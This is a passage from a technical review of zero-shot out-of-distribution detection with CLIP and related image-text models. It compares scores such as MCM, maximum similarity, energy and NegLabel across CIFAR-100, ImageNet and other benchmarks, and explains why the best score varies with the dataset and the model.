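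A near-OOD image probably has much the same pattern of similarities as an ID image. A photograph of an animal missing from the list will usually match one listed animal well, a few others moderately, and the listed furniture and vehicles hardly at all. Its maximum and average similarity can both look normal, and then no combination of the two will detect it.

The conclusion about energy still holds, since it is worse than maximum similarity on every set in the table at what appears to be τ = 0.01 and fails completely on OpenOOD v1.5 at τ = 1. MSP also remains behind MCM on OpenOOD v1.5, but it beats maximum similarity there by nine points. So with OpenAI's weights, even the low-temperature softmax is better than no softmax on this benchmark.

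LogitGap improves the results slightly. Its FPR95, averaged over the three sets, is 3.7 points lower than MCM's and 2.3 points lower than maximum similarity's, although maximum similarity is still slightly better on ImageNet-OOD. Choosing the number of classes using imitation OOD data, instead of keeping the top 20%, lowers the average only slightly further, to 74.9%. GL-MCM, which also compares the prompts with individual patches of the image, does about as well, at 75.3%.

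Independent results for LogitGap are less favourable. In one run on OpenOOD v1.5, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports an FPR95 of 60.0% for MCM, 59.1% for LogitGap and 53.1% for GL-MCM. LogitGap therefore lowers FPR95 by only 0.9 points relative to MCM, while GL-MCM, which uses image patches, lowers it by 6.9.

Liang and colleagues also combined LogitGap with prompts tuned on a few labelled images. On these sets, tuning alone with CoOp gave an average FPR95 of 80.6% with one image per class and 79.1% with four, no better than MCM without any training. Adding LogitGap lowered these to 78.7% and 76.5%. The best result, 71.7%, came from LogitGap with ID-Like, which also learns prompts for images that resemble the ID classes but don't belong to them. That result used one image per class, and with four the FPR95 rose to 79.4%.

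Another experiment in that paper treats sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet classes as OOD. This does not test OOD detection in the class-based sense, because a sketch of a goldfish still shows a goldfish, and a detector should accept it if "goldfish" is on the list.

### The gap to methods that add negative class names

If a near-OOD image looks normal to every score that uses only the ID prompts, an obvious remedy is to add prompts for other things. NegLabel takes its extra labels from WordNet, a large dictionary database. In its basic form, the score is the share of softmax probability that falls on the ID names:

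Σ_ID exp(s_c / τ) / (Σ_ID exp(s_c / τ) + Σ_neg exp(s_c / τ))

NegLabel splits the negative names into groups, computes this share for each group and averages the results. It can then detect an image from outside the ID classes even if the image resembles one of them, as long as it matches a negative name better.

Peng and colleagues point out that some of the added words may really describe ID classes, which lowers the score of ID images. Instead of trying to find and delete such words, they correct for them statistically. Suppose a proportion π of the words are ID-like. The average of exp(s/τ) over the true negatives is then

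(average over all the words − π · average over ID-like words) / (1 − π)

They approximate the ID-like words by adding a little random noise to the ID prompt embeddings, and set π to 0.5. The word list consists of 12,000 WordNet entries with many close neighbours in the embedding space.

Cao and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-3.5, to name classes that look like the ID classes without belonging to them. Their score, EOE, is the highest softmax probability among the ID names minus a quarter of the highest among the added names, at τ = 1. The high-temperature expansion shows how this relates to MCM. Up to constants, EOE ranks images by

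s_ID − 0.25 · s_neg − 0.75 · s̄

where s_ID and s_neg are the highest similarities to an ID name and an added name, and s̄ is the average over all the names. It is nearly MCM on a longer list, with a quarter of the average replaced by the best match among the added names.

| Method | FPR95, usual four sets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.93% | 90.82% |
| EOE | 30.09% | 92.96% |
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 94.21% |
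| Peng and colleagues | 22.37% | 94.52% |

On CLIP-B/16, MCM is about 14 to 22 points worse than these methods on the usual test. The gap is similar on OpenOOD v1.5, where *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports 46.2% for NegLabel and 41.5% for CSP, which builds its extra prompts from combinations of WordNet nouns and adjectives. LogitGap, at 59.1%, is 13 points worse than NegLabel and almost 18 worse than CSP. The advantage of negative names therefore does not depend on the contaminated images in Places.

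NegLabel's improvement over MCM depends on having the right names. About two-fifths of it on the usual test comes from iNaturalist, where FPR95 falls from 32.2% to 1.9%. WordNet contains many plant names, so using it is close to giving the detector the names of the OOD classes in advance. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 rose to 65.4% on iNaturalist and to 48.1% on average over the four sets, which is worse than MCM with no added names.

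## Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in 100 classes. The photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, but CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers enlarge them sevenfold in each direction, which makes them blurry. Each 16-by-16-pixel patch that CLIP-B/16 processes then covers just over two original pixels in each direction. According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, this model classifies 66.7% of the test images correctly, almost the same as on ImageNet-1k, which has ten times as many classes.

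### What counts as OOD

Papers use the name CIFAR-100 for three different tests. In one, the OOD images come from CIFAR-10, whose classes, such as truck and dog, are not in CIFAR-100 but resemble some that are, such as pickup truck and wolf. Another takes its OOD images from unrelated datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST or the photographed house numbers of SVHN. The third splits the CIFAR-100 classes into ID and OOD, which also shortens the list of prompts.

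Benchmark averages can mix these tests. OpenOOD v1.5, for example, includes two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small ImageNet photographs in 200 classes), and four far-OOD sets, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

### Giving CLIP the names of the OOD classes

In an early test of CLIP with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution dataset, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP-B/32 the names of all 110 CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes and applied a softmax. They used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score and obtained an AUROC of 94.68%. With the CIFAR-100 names alone, the AUROC was 69.49%. This lower figure must come from another score, presumably MSP, because the total probability would be 1 for every image.

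When CLIP is given both the ID and OOD class names, the task is to choose between two known sets of classes. If CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset instead, each score p becomes 1 − p and the ID and OOD labels swap, so AUROC does not change. Fort and colleagues report 94.68% whichever dataset is ID. With only the ID names, the choice of ID dataset matters a great deal, and AUROC is 89.17% when it is CIFAR-10.

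On SVHN, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. Fort and colleagues were thinking of applications where someone can name the likely outliers but has no pictures of them. The figures for ID names alone are more relevant to users who cannot name the outliers.

Negating the ID names does not help. When Fort and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 names with "the opposite of" each CIFAR-100 name, AUROC fell to 61.37%. This is probably because CLIP handles negation poorly. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that its similarities for photographs of dogs overlapped heavily between prompts for a photo with a dog and prompts for a photo without one. Their method, CLIPN, trains a second text encoder to represent negation, and they report an AUROC of 88.1% against CIFAR-10. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not reproduce CLIPN's results in 2025.

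Later results with ID names alone depend heavily on the model. Using MSP against CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 77.8% with a CLIP-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got 74.0% with OpenAI's CLIP-B/16. In 2023, Adaloglou and colleagues reached 94.2% with their version of MCM on the much larger CLIP ViT-G/14, within half a point of the 2021 result that needed the OOD names. Adaloglou and colleagues also averaged six prompts per class, so model size may not account for all of the improvement.

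### Splits within CIFAR-100

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats 20 consecutive CIFAR-100 classes as ID and the other 80 as OOD, and averages results over five such splits. CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, so closely related classes can be split between ID and OOD. For example, when the first 20 classes (apple to cattle) are ID, boy and beaver are ID while girl and otter are OOD.

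MSP on CLIP had an AUROC of 78.1 ± 3.1% (± standard deviation across splits). Esmaeilpour and colleagues' method, ZOC, reached 82.1 ± 2.1%. It trains a text generator on captioned photographs to suggest words for each test image, then adds these words to the ID class names. A detector that started from CLIP's weights and trained on labelled ID images did slightly better, at 83.5%.

Their algorithm applies the softmax to plain cosine similarities, which would make the baseline MCM instead of MSP. But in their examples, some words get over 10% of the probability even though the softmax covers at least 20 labels. That would be impossible at τ = 1, so they probably used CLIP's logit scale.

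When Wang and colleagues reran MSP in 2023, they got an AUROC of 74.76 ± 4.42% and an FPR95 of 84.3%. They attribute the lower AUROC to a weaker pre-trained model. The 3.3-point difference is about as large as the variation between splits, so it is weak evidence for that explanation unless both papers used the same splits.

### Five scores on three OOD sets

Wang and colleagues also treated all 100 classes as ID and compared five scores, using the CLIP-B/32 model trained on LAION-2B. Two of the scores, ReAct and ODIN, are new to the prompt setting here. ReAct caps unusually large activations in the last feature layer and then computes the energy score. ODIN computes the high-temperature softmax on a slightly changed input image.

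Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

| OOD images | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | ReAct | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.83 / 80.02 | 85.20 / 57.58 | 84.04 / 59.16 | 83.32 / 61.13 | 69.38 / 91.57 |
| ImageNet_R | 85.09 / 58.42 | 78.79 / 83.72 | 74.65 / 88.81 | 75.24 / 87.88 | 87.30 / 48.65 |
| LSUN | 82.51 / 68.88 | 89.02 / 61.21 | 87.37 / 68.87 | 88.59 / 63.12 | 93.32 / 32.21 |
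| Average | 81.81 / 69.11 | 84.34 / 67.51 | 82.02 / 72.28 | 82.38 / 70.71 | 83.33 / 57.48 |

LSUN contains images of scenes. ImageNet_R probably contains ordinary ImageNet photographs reduced in size, as in earlier small-image benchmarks, rather than the artistic renditions usually called ImageNet-R.

The ranking of the scores almost reverses between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet_R. MaxLogit, energy and ReAct, which all use the level of the similarities, do best against CIFAR-10. Against ImageNet_R, they accept 25 to 40 percentage points more of the OOD images than MSP and ODIN do. MaxLogit has the highest average AUROC (84.3%) when CIFAR-10 is included, but over ImageNet_R and LSUN alone, ODIN averages 90.3% and MaxLogit 83.9%.

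ODIN's good results do not carry over to ImageNet-1k, where its FPR95 with the same CLIP-B/32 model was 93.9%, compared with 78.1% for MSP. MCM is absent from the CIFAR-100 comparison, and ODIN would be a risky substitute for it, even though both apply a softmax at a high temperature. On ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, ODIN accepted 90.2% of OOD images, more than twice MCM's share in the 2022 results. ODIN's change to the input image, or some detail of the implementation, must have a large effect.

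ReAct makes little difference to the energy score's performance. It lowers FPR95 by almost six points on LSUN but raises it by two on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16 the difference is only 0.2 points. ReAct caps activations at a threshold normally set from the activations of ID images, so it needs data that the plain energy score does not.

### The July 2026 audit

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* provides the broadest comparison, applying the same scores to three image-text models. SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP. The figures are AUROC and FPR95, averaged over the six OpenOOD sets.

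| Score | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2-B/16 | PE-Core-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.1 / 86.9 | 77.4 / 85.9 | 87.2 / 49.0 |
| MaxLogit | 85.7 / 61.6 | 90.9 / 39.7 | 93.0 / 32.5 |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 64.4 / 76.7 | 65.5 / 73.8 | 53.8 / 75.9 |
| MCM | 76.3 / 82.8 | 78.8 / 85.7 | 91.5 / 35.3 |
| GL-MCM | 79.8 / 68.1 | 76.6 / 83.0 | 90.3 / 39.9 |

MaxLogit is the best of these scores on every model, whereas on ImageNet-1k with CLIP it was well behind MCM. The energy results suggest that MCM does worse than MaxLogit on CIFAR-100 because it subtracts the average similarity, which is useful evidence here. At τ = 1, energy is practically the average similarity, and its AUROC of 64.4% on CLIP means that this average tends to be higher for ID images, but on ImageNet-1k it tended to be lower. The other two models fit this explanation, as MaxLogit leads MCM by 12 AUROC points on SigLIP 2, where the average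 similarity is about as informative as on CLIP, but by only 1.5 points on PE-Core, where it is barely informative.

Methods that change which classes enter the score did not help. In a nearly identical run on CLIP-B/16, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 88.0%. NegLabel and CSP, which add other words to the prompts, had 88.7% and 81.1%.

The next table separates MCM's FPR95 by OOD set.

| OOD images | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2-B/16 | PE-Core-B/16 |
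|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.3% | 88.1% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 61.8% | 100.0% | 8.2% |
| SVHN | 63.4% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| Places365 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 55.3% |
| Textures | 92.0% | 94.1% | 31.7% |

With SigLIP 2, the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepts nearly every handwritten digit, while with PE-Core it accepts one in twelve. The "far" sets are not reliably easier to detect than CIFAR-10. CLIP and SigLIP 2 do worse than random scoring on Places365, perhaps because its photographs of scenes resemble CIFAR-100 classes such as forest, mountain, road and sea.

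In 2025, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on the same six OOD sets. The table gives average AUROC on the near-OOD sets, then on the far-OOD sets. TAG averages a score over several altered versions of the prompts, so the score in the MaxLogit row is not exactly plain MaxLogit.

| Score | CLIP-B/32 | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.8 / 80.0 | 73.6 / 79.1 | 80.1 / 84.5 |
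| GL-MCM | 68.7 / 79.7 | 75.2 / 83.4 | 83.0 / 88.0 |
| MaxLogit with TAG | 78.5 / 88.3 | 74.6 / 83.3 | 78.5 / 88.9 |
| NegLabel | 72.8 / 80.1 | 70.1 / 66.8 | 72.1 / 67.3 |

Their MCM result on CLIP-B/16, weighted by the number of OOD sets, is 77.3%, within about a point of the 2026 figure. On the near-OOD sets, MCM improves by 11 points from the smallest model to the largest. MaxLogit with TAG does not improve, so its lead of almost ten points over MCM becomes a small deficit. A user choosing between level and sharpness for CIFAR-100 would therefore have to test both on the particular model.

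### Methods that use ID images

The methods covered so far need only class names, except for ReAct and the detector trained on the CIFAR-100 splits. Adaloglou and colleagues also tested several ways of using the CIFAR-100 training images with CLIP ViT-G/14, again with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset.

| Score | ID data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | images | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis with k-means clusters | images | 72.8% |
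| Pseudo-label probe, energy | images and class names | 95.0% |
| Pseudo-label probe, relative Mahalanobis | images and class names | 97.1% |
| Mahalanobis | images and labels | 73.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | images and labels | 96.3% |
| Linear probe, MSP | images and labels | 94.1% |
| Linear probe, energy | images and labels | 96.3% |
| Linear probe, relative Mahalanobis | images and labels | 97.3% |

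Their own method, the pseudo-label probe, assigns each training image to the class whose prompt has the most similar CLIP embedding, then trains a linear layer with these classes as labels. With the relative Mahalanobis score, it comes within 0.2 points of the probe trained on true labels, so labelling the images by hand would gain very little on this model.

Using ID images does not always improve on the prompts alone, which achieve 94.2%. Nearest neighbour and ordinary Mahalanobis do worse than this, and MSP on the linear probe equals it. Subtracting the overall distance raises the Mahalanobis result by 23 points.

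The 73.1% for ordinary Mahalanobis is well below the result in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, where a Mahalanobis score on CLIP-B/16 had an average AUROC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 37.7%, the best CLIP result on CIFAR-100 in that comparison. That score was fitted on 1,000 unlabelled training images, with classes taken from CLIP's own predictions. Its average covers five OOD sets besides CIFAR-10, so the two results can both be right if the score works well on digits and textures but poorly on CIFAR-10. The two studies also used different models.

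Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list results for a small network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Its MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on the near-OOD sets, and zero-shot MCM matches this only with CLIP-L/14. On the far-OOD sets, the ResNet-18 reaches 77.8%, slightly below MCM on every CLIP model they tested.

COOkeD, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, averages the ResNet-18's probabilities with those of a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP. With CLIP-B/16, it reached an AUROC of 85.4% on the near-OOD sets and 89.5% on the far-OOD sets. With CLIP-L/14, it reached 90.1% and 92.8%. The highest AUROCs from the ResNet-18 alone were 81.4% on the near-OOD sets and 87.0% on the far-OOD sets, and they came from different scores.

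They also trained the classifiers on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. With CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution dataset, the AUROC of a fine-tuned ResNet-18 fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, below the 74.0% of zero-shot CLIP, which uses no labels. COOkeD fell from 84.3% to 78.0% but still scored higher than each of the classifiers it combines.

### Resolution, related classes and the length of the list

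Despite their low resolution, the images contain enough detail to separate the two CIFAR datasets. Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 of them by eye and reached an AUROC of about 96%. A vision transformer that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did equally well with Mahalanobis distance as the score.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* also tested MCM on CLIP-B/16 with the two datasets swapped. MCM accepted 88.7% of CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 was ID, but only 35.6% of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 was ID. Resolution alone cannot explain this difference, because the images and the model were the same in both tests. Low resolution might still make it harder for CLIP to distinguish CIFAR-100's finer classes. None of these studies tested the effect of resolution directly by shrinking ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and running the scores again.

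Fort and colleagues studied the effect of related classes by examining their fine-tuned transformer's worst errors. Some came from mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, including a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so a perfect detector would accept these images. Other errors involved cars and trucks that resembled buses and streetcars. None of these studies examined CLIP's errors in this way, but the experiment with OOD names suggests that CLIP can distinguish most of the related classes. Giving CLIP-B/32 the CIFAR-10 class names as well, so that it could compare "automobile" with "bus", raised AUROC by 25 points. The difficulty therefore comes largely from having only the ID names. Related classes also cannot explain why MCM accepts 62% of handwritten digits.

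*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* directly varied only one of the three factors, the length of the class list, and only on subsets of ImageNet. Longer lists hurt MaxLogit more than MCM there, so a list of 100 classes should suit MaxLogit better than one of 1,000. But length cannot fully explain MaxLogit's lead on CIFAR-100. On CLIP-B/16, MaxLogit's FPR95 is 21 points lower than MCM's on CIFAR-100 but only five points lower on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. With 200 ImageNet classes, MCM is already ahead by ten points.

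## Why the best score changes with the dataset and the model

Maximum similarity beats MCM on CIFAR-100 but loses to it on ImageNet-1k, even with the same CLIP model. To find out how common such reversals are, De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets for *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026). They used CLIP-B/16, the same image preprocessing and the same code for each score throughout. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST kept their usual OOD sets. The other 14 datasets shared the five OOD sets that OpenOOD v1.5 pairs with ImageNet-1k, so only the ID images and class list differed between them.

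The table gives FPR95 in per cent for seven of the datasets. EuroSAT contains satellite images. Quickdraw and Infograph are the line drawings and infographics from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles. The last two rows cover 16 datasets because they leave out a texture dataset that overlaps with the OOD images.

| ID dataset | MSP | Maximum similarity | Energy, τ = 1 | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
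|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| CUB-200 | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Caltech-101 | 34 | 34 | 95 | 27 | 22 | 27 | 24 |
| EuroSAT | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Infograph | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
| Mean | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
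| Worst | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Each of the seven detectors accepts more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. Five do so on ImageNet-1k or CIFAR-100. Maximum similarity does so only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, and GL-MCM only on those plus line drawings and satellite images. The evidence against these two is weaker because the shared OOD images in these tests may show classes on the ID list. For example, a detector that accepts a photograph of a flower can count as wrong only because the ID flowers are paintings.

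A second comparison added SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. It used all the images and covered five detectors, leaving out Mahalanobis and NegLabel. The detector with the lowest FPR95 changed with the model on seven of the 13 ID datasets, counting DomainNet once. In 33 of the 39 combinations of dataset and model, the estimated probability that the winning detector was really the best exceeded 95%.

### Average similarity and sharpness

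De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to the different information each score keeps. Energy at τ = 1 keeps the average similarity, MCM keeps the sharpness, and maximum similarity keeps the sum of the two. If the average separates ID from OOD images on one dataset and sharpness does so on another, none of the three scores can be best on both.

Their published AUROCs allow a direct test. The figures below are for CLIP-B/16.

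| ID dataset | Energy (average) | MCM (sharpness) | Maximum similarity (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 93.7% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | 41.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 49.1% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
| EuroSAT | 95.9% | 20.2% | 69.3% |

On CUB-200, as on other narrow class lists, both the average and the sharpness are informative. Adding them gives a better score than either alone, which is why maximum similarity has an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM.

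On ImageNet-1k, whose classes are varied, an image's average similarity to the classes is slightly misleading, so MCM gains by removing it. Caltech-101 is similar, except that the average is uninformative rather than misleading.

EuroSAT is the opposite case. A satellite image matches none of the ten land-type prompts clearly, and OOD images usually get a sharper softmax distribution than ID images. MCM therefore ranks most pairs the wrong way round, and its AUROC is 20%. It accepts every iNaturalist plant, for instance, probably because a close-up of a plant fits a prompt about vegetation better than a satellite image fits any prompt. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that sharpness carries little information here and that MCM is close to chance, but an AUROC of 20% is well below chance. Energy at τ = 1, which is useless on ImageNet-1k, is the best of the prompt-based scores on EuroSAT.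 The order is the same on Quickdraw, where FPR95 is 16% for energy, 40% for maximum similarity and 97% for MCM.

The pattern extends to the other datasets. On CLIP, maximum similarity has a higher AUROC than MCM on all eight datasets where energy's AUROC is above 64%, and a lower one on the five where it is below 55%. On SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, a 64% cutoff correctly identifies which of the two scores has the higher AUROC in 23 of 26 cases, with one tie and two errors. The cutoff comes from these same results, so this is a description rather than an independent test. Users also can't apply the cutoff to choose a score for a new task, because measuring energy's AUROC requires OOD images.

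*GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also measures sharpness in parts of an image, by computing a second MCM score from CLIP's features for individual patches. It takes the highest softmax probability over all patches and prompts, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the ordinary MCM score. On ImageNet-1k, the patch score alone had an FPR95 of 73.6%, far worse than MCM's 42.7%, but the combined score reached 35.3%.

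The patch score did better than MCM when the ID images were everyday scenes from MS-COCO that also contained OOD objects, with an FPR95 of 65.3% against 74.0%. In such scenes the ID object may fill only a small part of the image. Miyai and colleagues therefore used a weight of 0.5 for ImageNet-1k and 1 for multi-object photographs, so a user has to know what kind of image to expect. In the 2026 audit, GL-MCM did worse than MCM on CUB-200, at 47% against 23%.

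### The length of the class list

To isolate the effect of the number of classes, De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes, eight for each size, and kept the OOD images fixed. Maximum similarity fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew.

Two effects could produce this. A longer list gives OOD images closer accidental matches, which raise their highest similarity and their sharpness by about the same amount. But the maximum-similarity scores are more spread out, so losing the same amount of separation harms detection more with that score.

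Suppose the ID and OOD averages differ by 0.08 on both scores, and the scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.020 for maximum similarity and 0.015 for sharpness. FPR95 is then about 1% for maximum similarity and almost 0% for sharpness. If a longer list reduces the difference to 0.05, FPR95 rises to about 20% for maximum similarity and 5% for sharpness.

The number of classes also affects how precisely MCM estimates the average it subtracts. With ten classes, this average depends on only nine similarities besides the best one. If those vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.025, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.008, which adds noise to the score. With 1,000 classes, this noise falls to 0.0008, so MCM has a more precise estimate of the image's general closeness to prompts.

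The length of the class list still matters less than which classes are on it. CUB-200 and the 200-class subset of ImageNet both have 200 classes, yet maximum similarity has an FPR95 23 points lower than MCM's on CUB-200 and 10 points higher on the ImageNet subset.

### What the two signals leave out

On paintings and infographics, every prompt-based score without added names has an FPR95 of at least 83%. The Mahalanobis score does little better, at 90% on paintings and 81% on infographics. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that neither signal is reliable there, although some of the apparent errors may be photographs of listed classes. Either way, knowing the level and sharpness does not help in choosing a score.

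The explanation also fits Mahalanobis loosely. The paper treats Mahalanobis as a counterpart of level in feature space because both do well on CUB-200. But on EuroSAT, Quickdraw and MNIST, Mahalanobis makes almost no errors, while maximum similarity accepts 61%, 40% and 24% of OOD images. Mahalanobis can use the fact that the ID images in each dataset are all satellite images or all line drawings.

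The Mahalanobis score may have failed on ImageNet-1k because it was fitted to too few images, rather than because the dataset is broad. In a stricter comparison, where its FPR95 was again 97%, De la Jara and colleagues fitted the score to 1,000 unlabelled images, an average of one per class. If a class has only one image, that image is the class mean and adds nothing to the covariance estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the score would perform on ImageNet-1k with enough images.

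### Added class names as a third signal

The names NegLabel adds provide information that neither the average nor the sharpness contains. Compared with MCM, they lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1k but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST.

NegLabel chooses words that are unlike the ID names, but its choices change little from task to task. De la Jara and colleagues found that 89.5% to 93.0% of the words chosen for other datasets were the same as those for ImageNet. They conclude that WordNet's coverage limits the method, since the word list suits ImageNet-style tasks and hardly adapts to others. Another likely factor is that a blurry or unusual ID image matches its own class name only weakly, so one of the thousands of added words can easily match it better.

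An unusual style does not always cause this problem. Peng and colleagues used artistic renditions of ImageNet classes as the ID images, with the usual four OOD sets. MCM's FPR95 was 76.7%, compared with 42% to 44% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while NegLabel's was only 20.6%. A painting of a goldfish may match "goldfish" less sharply than a photograph does but still match it better than the unrelated words. NegLabel also led on paintings and infographics in the audit.

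The best word list also depends on the OOD images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that annotators agreed show none of the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. As word lists, they compared WordNet with names they got by asking the language model GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ID class. The table gives NegLabel's FPR95, averaged over eight image-text models.

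| OOD images | WordNet | GPT-5.4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

WordNet works better than the generated names for images far from the ID classes, but worse for close relatives of those classes. Combining the lists helps on ImageNet-OOD but loses part of WordNet's advantage on iNaturalist and Places. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names of the objects in their 655 photographs, FPR95 fell to 13.8%. The models can therefore distinguish most of these objects from the ID classes when given the right names.

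### Differences between models

Level and sharpness describe where a model's signal lies but do not explain why. On MNIST, switching from CLIP to SigLIP 2 raises MCM's FPR95 from 32% to 89% but lowers maximum similarity's from 23% to 10%, which the algebra does not predict.

In the audit, using CLIP's best score for a dataset on the other two models adds less than nine points to FPR95 in all but two cases. In one of those two, Caltech-101 on PE-Core, MSP accepts 32.5% of OOD images and maximum similarity accepts 12.4%, although MSP is the best of the five scores for that dataset on CLIP. The best score for a single dataset can change with the model, but maximum similarity has the lowest mean FPR95 over the 13 datasets on all three models, at 41.3% on CLIP, 31.1% on SigLIP 2 and 27.1% on PE-Core.

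Rozumnyi and colleagues also found that the best score varies with the model when the ID dataset stays the same. They tested seven prompt-based scores on their 655 photographs with eight models, including two sizes of CLIP and newer models such as SigLIP 2. GL-MCM had the lowest FPR95 on four models, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities had the lowest on the other four. NegLabel with WordNet beat the best of these scores on six models and lost on two. Their "MCM" uses τ = 0.01, which makes it MSP, so these results don't show how MCM performs at τ = 1.

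Two studies of ordinary classifiers examine the role of training more directly. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, much more than either factor alone. Only the type of OOD image explained more, at 34%. Several detectors performed best, or nearly so, on the original ResNet-50 recipe, which suggests that their designers had fitted them to it. The same could have happened with scores developed mainly on CLIP-B/16, although Krumpl and colleagues tested no image-text models.

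Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which detectors would work well on a new model without using any OOD images for that model. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely the class means line up with the classifier's weight vectors. Across VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the 22 scores tended to be ranked similarly on networks with similar geometry.

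They then trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to suggest about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. The best suggestion came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single fixed score did. That comparison favours the predictor, because it counts only the best of about eight suggestions. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the predictor's suggestions came about 36% closer for near and intermediate OOD images and 65% closer for far ones.

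On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP only to sort the OOD datasets by distance, so we don't yet know whether CLIP's geometry could predict the best prompt-based score.

### Taking the lowest of three percentiles

De la Jara and colleagues propose requiring an image to pass on all of the signals instead of choosing between them. Their method, the Complementary Evidence Guard, adds a level score and a sharpness score to the user's chosen base score. The level score combines the highest similarity of the whole image with the highest similarities of its ten most confident patches. The sharpness score combines the centred maximum with a measure of how clearly one region of the image stands out.

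The method converts each of the three scores to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images and uses the lowest percentile as the final score. An image at the 60th percentile on MCM, the 55th on sharpness and the 1st on level gets a final score of 1. In the four-image example, a low level would lower image D's final score and a lack of sharpness would lower image C's, while A and B could pass.

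With MCM as the base score, average FPR95 fell from 42.6% to 30.5% across five equally weighted tasks, which were ImageNet with 1,000 and 200 classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The two ImageNet tasks contributed less than two of the 12 points, and the rest came from CIFAR and MNIST. On ImageNet-1k alone, FPR95 fell from 60.0% to 53.9%. The method was developed on smaller samples from the same five tasks, so the result is not a test on new datasets.

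Taking a minimum has a cost, because each added score can reject ID images. If the three percentiles were independent, the threshold would have to drop from the 5th percentile to about 1.7 to keep 95% of ID images. A score that carries no new information should therefore make detection worse. The control experiments confirm this for MCM:

| Added to MCM | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6% |
| Random noise | 54.1% |
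| Entropy | 47.2% |
| Variance of the logits | 47.2% |
| Sharpness | 37.5% |
| Level | 32.0% |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5% |

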